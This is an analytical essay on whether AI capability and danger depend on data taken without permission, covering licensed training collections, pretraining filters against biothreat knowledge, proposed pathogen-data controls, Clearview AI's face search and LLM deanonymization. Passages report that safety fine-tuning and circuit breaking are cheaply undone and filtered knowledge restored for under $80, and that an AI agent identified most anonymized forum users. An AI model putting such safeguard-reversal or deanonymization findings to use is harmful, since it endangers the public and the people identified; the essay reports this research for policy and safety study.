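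Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is far ahead overall, but the table suggests two separate reasons for the gap. On everyday situations, Qwen3 barely improves on Llama 1, which was trained on one thirty-sixth as much text. Comma's weakness there comes from the kinds of text missing from its training data, and adding more of the kinds it already has would probably not fix it. On school subjects and programming, Llama 1 is even further behind Qwen3 than Comma is, although Llama 1 was trained on unlicensed web pages. Permission can't explain that part of the gap, and better data preparation and a much longer training run are more likely explanations.

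However, the best support for the dependence premise is that a long training run needs a lot of text. Qwen3 trained on roughly eighty times as many tokens as the Common Pile held. Developers can repeat a small collection, but Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes, after which the benefit fades. By the scaling formula, going from one trillion tokens to 36 trillion lowers the loss by between 0.06 and 0.11, about twenty-five times the effect of the 8 percent cut. This is a rough estimate, because the calculation goes well beyond the range in which DeepMind tested the formula.

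The supply of openly licensed text is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, and other groups are collecting text in other languages. Gienapp, Schröder and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of 154 billion tokens of German in *The German Commons*. They consider it infeasible to get consent from authors across the whole web, so they don't expect page-by-page licensing to make up the shortfall.

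### Later tests of licensed collections

A more controlled comparison is less flattering to the Common Pile. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models of the same design on nine different collections, with the same settings and the same amount of computing. At 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, they measured the following averages over eleven tests:

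- FineWeb-Edu, the educational web pages that the opt-out study also used, scored 0.57.
- MixtureVitae, which consists mainly of text under permissive licences, scored 0.56.
- The cleaned Common Pile scored 0.50.
- Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, scored 0.47.

The two purely conventional licensed collections scored below every carefully filtered web collection at all four model sizes in the study. However, none of the eleven tests measured programming, the Common Pile's strongest area.

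The MixtureVitae collection shows that the shortfall isn't inevitable. Nguyen, May and colleagues (*MixtureVitae*, 2025) built it by combining permissively licensed text with other sources they judged to carry little legal risk. They reduced the share of ordinary web pages and added a great deal of mathematics, code, worked reasoning and instructions, much of it written by AI models. The collection ranked eighth of nine when used to train the smallest models and fourth when used to train the largest. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone doesn't predict performance.

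MixtureVitae tied with FineWeb-Edu overall, but the results varied by test. MixtureVitae did much better on two tests that reward practice with instructions and exam-style questions, while FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59 on the other nine. MixtureVitae made up for missing web text with material that trained different skills, and some of that material came from models that had themselves been trained on other data.

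The largest attempt at a compliant model is Apertus, built by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They applied websites' opt-outs as of January 2025 even to older copies of the web, and filtered out personal information. Their models came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. A website that has not opted out has still not given permission, so Apertus met a looser standard than the Comma models did. That standard allowed it to use many times more text.

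Apertus remains behind the leading models. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the original 70-billion-parameter version is well behind similarly sized open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi, who works with Apertus at the Swiss firm Artificialy, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared in September 2025. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the larger model got another 2 trillion tokens of training. Two companies that tested the new version told Ibrahim that it was better but had not caught up.

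It is hard to say how much of this is due to the data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that a fully open project has to forgo some data and that its performance suffers. Magnolfi's colleague Damiano Binaghi thought that relying on verifiable public data might reduce quality only slightly. But the Swiss team also used languages other than English for about 40 percent of its training text, and had to share a public supercomputer. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project did not aim to compete with private companies' most advanced models. A private company with the same data rules and a much larger budget would presumably have done better.

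### What Meta and OpenAI said about the text they needed

The best evidence that companies thought they needed unlicensed text comes from a lawsuit that the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors filed against Meta in 2023. The court later unsealed many of Meta's internal messages. In one, a director of product management described the pirate site Library Genesis as essential for matching the best models in every category of test. Meta's researchers had experimented with adding books from the site to the training data, and press accounts of the documents reported gains of around 5 percent on some question-answering tests.

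In court, Meta played down the value of the books. Its expert calculated that a single book changed a model's scores by less than 0.06 percent, which is no more than random variation. A library of millions of books is still useful to a model, even though one novel among billions of pages is almost worthless. The figure helped Meta argue that it owed an individual author little, but the claim that advanced capability depends on data taken without permission is about the value of the whole library.

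The experiments compared training with books to training without them, not pirated books to bought ones, which would have contained the same words. Meta had looked into licences first, and its managers discussed spending up to $100 million. They found that publishers often didn't hold the necessary rights, which belonged to individual authors, and that no organization could sell those rights in bulk. The company gave up and turned to the pirate sites. This is good evidence that lawful access was slow and awkward in 2023, though Meta never found out what a determined effort would have produced. Anthropic later bought millions of books.

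OpenAI told a committee of the British House of Lords, in evidence published in January 2024, that training the leading models would be "impossible" without copyrighted materials. It added that training only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old would not produce systems that met people's needs.

OpenAI's statement is probably correct about copyright, which covers almost everything written in living memory, from novels to forum posts. That includes most modern text under an open licence, because the author keeps the copyright and gives everyone permission to use the text. The Comma models were trained mostly on recent papers, code and forum posts under such licences, so they too depended on copyrighted materials. But the statement does not address how well a developer could do with permission to use copyrighted text. OpenAI was also asking legislators not to require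 licences, so it had a reason to present the alternative as hopeless.

Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, rejected a similar argument, calling it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would halt the technology's development. He reasoned that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from these products, and would find a way to pay for the works if the works were as necessary as they said.

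### What developers could have used instead

Licensing is the most direct substitute for taking data without permission, and AI companies already buy licences. In early 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, a kind of informal writing that open collections lack. Reddit could sell this access in bulk because its terms of service give it a licence from every user. Such a deal addresses copyright better than privacy, since users also write about other people.

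Books cost more to license. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 per title for three years, split evenly between author and publisher. At that price, the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would have cost about $2.4 billion. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a whole pretraining collection would also cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. The largest companies could raise sums like these, but universities and most start-ups couldn't. A strict licensing rule would therefore have limited the number of developers more than it limited what the richest could build.

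Buying copies is cheaper than licensing, at least where courts allow developers to train on purchased copies, as Judge Alsup did in Anthropic's case. A second-hand paperback costs a few dollars. Developers can buy books and journals this way, but not most web pages, which were never for sale.

Developers can also have a model write the training text. Microsoft researchers showed in 2023 that a small model, phi-1, could solve about half of a standard set of programming problems after training on roughly 7 billion tokens of selected code and textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The new model needs less human writing this way, but GPT-3.5 had itself learned from an enormous amount of text, including much of the web. A developer who trains on its output still depends indirectly on that text, as with distillation generally. To avoid this, the first model in the chain would have to be trained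 on lawful text, and if that made it weaker, it would presumably write worse textbooks.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs the least text from other people. The developer supplies mathematics problems with known answers, or programming tasks with automatic tests, and a program scores the model's attempts. The model produces the reasoning itself, so the developer doesn't need reasoning written by people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model trained this way. This training raised its score on a demanding American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71.0 percent without giving it any worked solutions to imitate.

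DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a model it had already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some problems, because the checking program rewards only correct solutions. It is unclear how good that starting model has to be. One trained on licensed text and strong in code and science might be good enough for reinforcement learning to close much of the remaining gap in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning would help less with skills that no program can easily check, such as giving sound practical advice about everyday objects, and the Comma models did worse than their rivals on a test of that kind of knowledge.

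### Impossibility, delay or cost

The evidence points to delay and extra cost, and the amount of each depends on which data counts as unlawfully gathered.

If "data taken without permission" means only pirated books and pages whose owners had objected, the case that advanced capability depends on it is weak. Removing the objecting websites from training data made no measurable difference to the general ability of small models, and companies could have bought many of the books. Models would have been weaker in some specialized subjects until someone paid for medical and scientific publishers' text. A company that had to negotiate for books in 2023 would have released its next model later, or a slightly worse one on time.

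The claim that advanced capability depends on unlawfully gathered data is much stronger if "unlawfully gathered" covers every page that a developer copied without asking. A developer in 2020 who used only openly licensed English text would have had perhaps 250 billion tokens, judging by the present size and growth of the Common Pile. That would have been enough for the models of the day, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion, but it would have become a serious constraint within three years. However, few courts have treated all such copying as unlawful, and early US rulings have mostly accepted training itself as fair use.

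Two rough measures put the delay at about two years. Comma v0.1-1T, released in June 2025, matched a model that Meta had released in February 2023, and Magnolfi put Apertus about two years behind at its launch. Both figures probably overstate the effect of the data, because small public teams with modest computing budgets built these models. But they may understate it in one respect, because the compliant teams borrowed designs, settings and filtering methods that others had worked out by training on unlicensed text. If every developer had worked under the same restriction from the start, those methods might have come later too, and investors might have been slower to pay for larger models.

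All of these experiments are small next to the most advanced systems of 2026. The two controlled comparisons used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the Comma models have 7 billion. Apertus is much larger, but its original training took only about 6 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, estimated by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. That is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 for the most advanced models. Nobody has trained a compliant model at the scale of the most advanced 2026 systems, so how much capability one would lose by using only permitted data has not been measured. The medical result suggests that the loss of specialized knowledge could grow with scale, while MixtureVitae's rise through the rankings suggests that a well-designed lawful collection could do better in larger models than in small ones.

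## Whether the dangerous knowledge lies in data taken without permission

Even if developers could have built almost equally capable models from lawful data, their models might have learned about biological weapons from the unlawful data, as the hazard premise implies. That premise holds only if dangerous abilities come from particular text and developers took most of that text unlawfully. Data-filtering experiments, in which researchers remove chosen material before training, give good evidence on the first condition.

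### A model that never read about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained language models from scratch with and without text on the biology most relevant to weapons. They wanted to know whether a model that had never read this material would be harder to tamper with. They were concerned about open-weight models because anyone who has a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests in a few hundred steps.

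Their filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the collection, and more than 91 percent passed this way. A small classifier then estimates how likely each of the other documents is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and rejects those above a chosen score. The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents to tell sensitive virology from an ordinary biology lesson. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used in training.

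The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms. This eliminated 8.42 percent of the documents in the main collection and 9.36 percent of those in a smaller, more specialized collection used at the end of training. The weaker version applied the classifier to the smaller collection and removed only 4.96 percent of it. The classifier therefore classed nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught there as harmless.

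Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach the same total.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is safe to publish. One question asks which virus-based carrier delivers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also need to know. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. This overstates its knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the researchers made two harder versions. For one, they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answers alone. For the other, they presented each answer separately and checked which one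 the model rated most probable.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options. They scored below the unfiltered model on the 868 multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, lowered scores slightly more. The filters had little effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

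Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one training run to try to put the knowledge back would cost only about $50 in computing for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it.

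Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues prepared another 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could similarly look up information that was filtered out, although its user could usually run the same search. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using a supplied passage, but no defence in the study withstood supplied passages combined with further training.

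A dangerous ability therefore needs both specialized facts and the general skill to read and reason about them. The facts came from a small part of the training text and the skill from the rest, so filtering out biology text leaves the skill in place.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect when they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities.

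### What happens in larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering works better as models grow, even though larger models can learn more from whatever a filter misses. They removed medical content from educational web pages and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They used medicine as a proxy for weapons knowledge because models this small learn too little about weapons to show whether a filter has worked.

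Researchers have compared removing whole documents from training data with removing single tokens. Under the second method, an article about water-saving farms could lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep everything else. Models learn from fragments like this. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown:

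slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

For the largest models, removing documents slowed learning about 30-fold, while removing tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold. In medicine, the model trained without those tokens did no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

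The slowdown grows with size because the unfiltered models improve faster. As a simplified version, suppose that medical loss falls in proportion to C^−g for unfiltered models and C^−f for filtered ones, where C is the amount of computing and f is smaller than g. If the two curves start together at C = 1, a filtered model trained with C matches an unfiltered one trained with C^(f/g), so

slowdown = C^(1 − f/g)

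If f is half of g, a hundredfold increase in computing gives a slowdown of 10, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives a slowdown of 100.

The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing tokens slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects. The filtered models could still recognize medicine as a topic. When Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

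Weapons knowledge may not behave the same way. Medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, and weapons research may be harder to separate from vaccine research than medicine is from everything else. The largest model tested is also small by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to think that filtering stops working as models grow.

### Protein models, Evo 2 and ESM3

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models. These models train on chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to predict amino acids that have been hidden. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. That helps in designing medicines, but could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

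The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and left predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. As with the medical filter, the effect grew with model size. The researchers scored how closely the models' predictions about viral mutations matched laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, this score rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and 0.071 for filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally.

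Very little data was responsible for much of this. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent of all entries, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8 percent of entries, raised it by 0.161. So the narrower filter had almost two thirds of the effect, although the broader one removed 42 times as many entries. But retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the decline in predicting mutations, and the researchers could not be confident of any decline for the other families.

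The lost ability was also cheap to restore: further training closed the gap for the largest model with less than $80 of computing. The cost was well under a dollar for the smallest models and rose with size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable data, an omission the authors considered reasonable because most of the data is public. They withheld their models and the code for restoring the ability. Each result comes from a single training run on one type of model.

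Developers relied on this kind of filter before anyone had measured how easily it could be reversed. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the version they released openly. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that Evo 2 was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses as a result, and that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters. Filtering alone is a weak justification because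 reversing it costs less than $80.

### Is the hazardous text the unlawful text?

These experiments strongly suggest that dangerous knowledge depends on particular content. They offer much weaker support for the hazard premise, because the researchers selected data for removal by subject, not legal status. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3, for example, left out viral data because of what a model might learn from it.

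Legality and hazard can combine in four ways, and there are real examples of each.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | Virus genomes in public archives such as GenBank | Old novels from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books |
| **Unlawful** | Child sexual abuse images linked from the LAION-5B dataset | Anthropic's pirated copies of the novel *The Herd* |

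In biology, a great deal of the hazardous material is in the top row, whereas most of it would be in the bottom row if the hazard premise were true. The US National Library of Medicine, a government body, hosts GenBank and its sister archives. According to War on the Rocks, American repositories like these are designed to put archival access and scientific openness first. Maiwald and colleagues took all their sequences from public sources and used no personal data. Anyone could freely download the viral proteins that made such a difference to their models.

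Much the same is true of written research. The openly licensed Common Pile includes a large section of biomedical papers from the PubMed archive. Rathi and Radford used those papers to test whether filtered models could relearn medical knowledge, with text from Project Gutenberg as a harmless comparison. The two sources covered different subjects, but both were lawful.

RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "biosecurity information hazards" for findings that are scientifically valuable but could cause serious harm if misused (RAND, 2025). Scientists usually want such findings published. In 2011, two teams submitted papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals, and an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. The board reversed its advice after the teams revised the papers, and both appeared in 2012. The dispute was about what readers might do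 with the results, and nobody had taken anything without permission.

Pirated novels are almost certainly harmless, but Library Genesis also holds scientific and technical books, and other pirate sites specialize in paywalled journal articles. Some of that material must be hazardous. But a developer can buy a virology textbook, so enforcing copyright would change how the developer got the book without making its contents any safer.

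In computer security, too, it seems that a model could learn much of what it needs to attack a computer from material that its authors chose to share. The Comma models learned to program from openly licensed code, and they do it better than older models trained on unlicensed web pages. Public databases also describe thousands of known software flaws so that people can fix them.

Fan and colleagues found that medical pages from websites that had opted out raised a model's score on biomedical questions by 1.6 points. Someone could cite this to defend the hazard premise, since it shows that permission and specialized knowledge overlap to some extent. But their opt-out filter had a small effect on this neighbouring subject, while the stronger biothreat filter reduced one measure of biothreat knowledge to chance. Each filter removed about 8 percent of a web collection, measured in tokens for one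 and documents for the other. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed. A better experiment would measure how much of the text caught by a biothreat filter comes from pirate libraries or websites that opted out, but nobody seems to have published one.

Even if many hazardous documents came from unlawful sources, removing them might not make a model much less dangerous. Suppose that 30 percent did. Removing them would probably reduce the model's dangerous knowledge by much less than 30 percent, because many of the remaining documents would repeat the same facts, much as other websites repeated the news in the opt-out study.

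### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The premise is strongest where the law bans material for its content rather than its ownership. LAION-5B is a list of links to 5.85 billion images on the public web, with their captions. LAION, the German non-profit that the photographer Robert Kneschke sued, published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it linked to 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

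LAION withdrew the dataset almost immediately. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists kept by child-protection organizations, about one in 2.6 million, and released the cleaned version in August 2024. People who had already downloaded the original still had it, and the models trained on it did not change.

Removing the images was right whether or not it affected any model, because the children in them suffer further harm each time someone copies or views the images. It is much less clear that the removal stops a model from generating new abuse images. Thiel cautioned that the illegal images might not add much to what a model could already do by combining what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sexual activity, both of which it could have learned from lawful pictures. He thought the illegal images probably still had some influence, and was particularly worried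 about repeated copies, which could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

Removing every illegal image from training data can still leave much of the danger, because a model might combine what it learns from lawful pictures. In 2024 Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, recommended that developers also keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content in training data, which means excluding lawful pictures.

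Combination was a smaller problem in the protein experiments. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on some families of viruses, their models mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest, so data on one family was a poor substitute for data on another. A narrow filter may work better for viral proteins than for images, at least in models of the size they tested.

### Controlling new data on pathogens

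Several proposals from 2026 would restrict hazardous biological data before it reaches developers. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, ranked by the expected danger of what a model could learn from the data. Most biological data would stay at level 0.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
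| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who used the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or avoid detection | Only for people with a verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or medicines | Approval for each use |
| 4 | How altered viruses become more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural ones | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

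At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their program to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, its parameters would have to stay in that environment. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies and to scientists with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

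The rules that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would cover only newly created data, classifying hazardous data before it becomes generally available. Viral sequences already in public archives would stay there. The plan could keep data from future experiments on more dangerous variants out of training collections, but it would not remove what models have learned from existing archives.

It also depends on an assumption that the authors acknowledge needs more testing. They expect the most dangerous abilities to come from data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. Some models already predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can do this well for the properties that matter most, the sequences at level 1 would be more dangerous than their level implies, and the authors say they would have to revise the levels. The protein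 study supports their approach more, because its models needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict that family well. Restricting data on the most dangerous families could therefore have an effect.

Restrictions would have a drawback for medicine. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how such a system would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That would help once officials had recognized an outbreak, but scientists might still lose time in the days before. Existing controls on human genetic data are a discouraging precedent, since committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on an access request.

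*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, also argues for such controls on biological data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access to American biological data more generally, partly because scattered and incompatible databases hold back research. Harvard's Belfer Center (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, recommends that the government classify biological data by risk. The United States has no federal framework for judging the dangers of such training data, and a June 2026 executive order on reviewing advanced models covers only cybersecurity. Developers have also done little. The Belfer Center cites a review of about 370 biological models in which fewer than 3 percent of the accompanying publications described any safeguard, such as filtered data, limits on access or tests for dangerous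 abilities.

### What a filter should select for

A developer who wants a less dangerous model should filter out hazardous text, whether or not it is licensed. Filtering by permission instead would keep open-access virology papers and discard pirated novels. That could make the model somewhat worse at language and would remove almost none of its knowledge of pathogens.

A filter for hazardous content doesn't settle the developer's legal duties either, since it would leave pirated novels in the collection. Developers need both filters and should record the results separately, because a single "approved" label wouldn't show whether someone had checked a document's licence, its contents or both.

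A record of where each document came from, and not only whether its use was permitted, is useful for both filters. A document from a virology journal deserves a closer look whether the developer bought it, downloaded it under an open licence or took it from a pirate site. Laws that require developers to track their sources could therefore help with safety even when permission has no bearing on the danger.

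Filtering out hazardous data also removes knowledge that some people need, such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. The model's ability to use information in the prompt, which is a weakness when anyone can download the model, would then be an advantage. Developers of open-weight models can't control access this way, and because a filtered ability is easy to restore, the risk depends largely on who can get the data.

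If the proposed data levels became law, a lack of permission would be a better indicator of danger. Level 4 data would require approval because of what it could teach a model, so a company's training on it without approval would be a warning about the model itself, unlike training on a novel without permission.

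## What personal data adds: surveillance, identification and persuasion

The hazard premise is weak in biology, where most of the hazardous data can be lawfully downloaded, but stronger for abilities that consist of knowing about particular people. A program that identifies strangers from photographs needs photographs of those strangers, and privacy law in many countries forbids collecting such photographs in bulk without permission.

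### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI in 2017. The company sells a search engine for faces, mainly to police forces. According to Public Citizen's summary of the American class action *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the plaintiffs accused Clearview of covertly copying more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites.

A crawler first copies the pictures, along with details such as the address of the page. A neural network then measures each face and turns it into a vector, or list of numbers. Clearview keeps the pictures and vectors indefinitely, according to Canadian Lawyer. Developers train such networks so that two pictures of one person get similar vectors and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. When a detective uploads a picture, the program computes its vector q and compares it with each stored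 vector x, typically with a formula such as

similarity = (q · x) / (|q| × |x|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ. The detective gets the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from, which often name the person.

The system therefore combines a general skill with a store of knowledge. A developer could teach a network to compare faces using pictures of paid volunteers, but the network could not then identify anyone else without a picture of them to compare:

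chance of finding someone = chance that the collection includes them × chance that the search then picks them out

If Clearview deleted every picture and vector of a person, it could not identify that person, however much it improved its network. A language model trained on pirated books, by contrast, still works after the copies are deleted.

A larger collection also contains more lookalikes. If a program wrongly accepted one comparison in a billion, a search of 50 billion pictures would produce about 50 false matches. A Clearview search pointed to Randal Quran Reid as a suspect in thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Police in Georgia arrested him in 2022, and he spent six days in jail.

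Regulators and courts in several countries have acted against the company.

| Date | Place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Illinois | A settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union bars most private companies in the US from using the database |
| May 2022 | United Kingdom | Fine of £7.55 million and an order to delete UK residents' data, both under challenge |
| 2022 | Italy, Greece and France | Fines of €20 million each, with orders to delete residents' data |
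| September 2024 | Netherlands | Fine of €30.5 million and a ban on using the service |
| March 2025 | US federal court | A class-action settlement gives the people in the database a stake in the company |
| February 2026 | British Columbia | An appeal court upholds findings that Canadian privacy law applies to the company |

The British case shows how slowly this can go. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it held that the data protection law did not cover Clearview's service, which clients used for law enforcement and national security, as Slaughter and May explain. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled this a legal error, according to the British data regulator, the ICO (2025). It sent the case to a new tribunal, Faegre Drinker (2025) reported, so the fine is still not final. In October 2026 Clearview was arguing that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and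 that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Clearview has an interest in exaggerating the order's effect, but the claim about its business is plausible because the pictures are most of what it sells.

Clearview did not have the cash to compensate everyone in the American class action, so the plaintiffs' lawyers accepted a 23 percent stake in the company to end the case (Fortune, 2024). As a result, people who objected to being in Clearview's database now stand to gain if the company becomes more valuable.

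None of this has made the system less capable. When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview, the company was advertising more than 50 billion photographs, according to Fortune (2024). Vlačihová reports in *60 miliard tváří* that the figure has since reached 60 billion, and considers the case a test of European enforcement that is going badly. *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026) reports that Clearview left Canada during an investigation by privacy commissioners. It still has government customers in the United States, including the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which sought six accounts for missing-person investigations (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*).

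Clearview is also developing a tool that could follow a face search with automated research on the person's background and associates, as Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* described in September 2026. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reports that the tool can find possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts. The legal action has restricted who can use Clearview, but the company's collection has grown about twentyfold since 2020.

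### Why the identical-models argument is weaker here

Permission by itself does not change what a system can do or how easily it can be misused. Two developers who train in the same way on the same books get the same model, even if only one of them paid. Likewise, if billions of people had agreed to be in Clearview's collection, its face search engine would work just as well and a stalker could misuse it just as easily.

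But the argument matters less in practice because Clearview had no realistic lawful alternative. Anthropic could replace pirated books by buying and scanning printed ones, but no company could have bought 60 billion pictures of identifiable people with their consent, because nobody was selling them. Clearview would have had to ask people one at a time, and those with most reason to fear a face search would probably have refused. Enforcing privacy law before Clearview built its collection would have prevented the face search or limited it to volunteers. The premise that a dangerous capability depends on unlawfully gathered data is therefore much stronger for Clearview than for language models.

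The best objection is that governments have their own lawful collections. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the FBI's face-recognition unit could search more than 641 million photographs, from sources such as driving licences, visas and police files. That is about a hundredth of what Clearview now has, but one good picture per person may be enough to identify most adults. A government can also change the law to allow a larger collection. Privacy law can therefore keep the ability to identify most adults from private companies more reliably than from governments.

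### What language models know about people

A language model can reveal information about a person that it memorized in training, inferred from text the user supplied, or looked up. Removing personal information from the training data directly prevents only memorization.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether the Pythia models, a family of openly published language models, had memorized 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from their training data. The researchers gave each model the words that came before the detail in the original document and checked whether it continued with the exact detail. The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6 percent of the details, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 percent. This ability clearly comes from training on personal data, but it is of limited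 use to a stalker, who would need the words that came before a phone number and could often find the number on the same page.

Inference needs much less stored information about the person. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and location. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85 percent right on its first guess. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions in Melbourne, and the model named the city. *SPARC* (2026), which extends this research to transcribed speech, notes that the inferences did not rely on verbatim memory of the training data. In the Melbourne example, the model needed only the comment and some knowledge of the city's traffic rules, which it could learn from a licensed guidebook.

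Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to the agent. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

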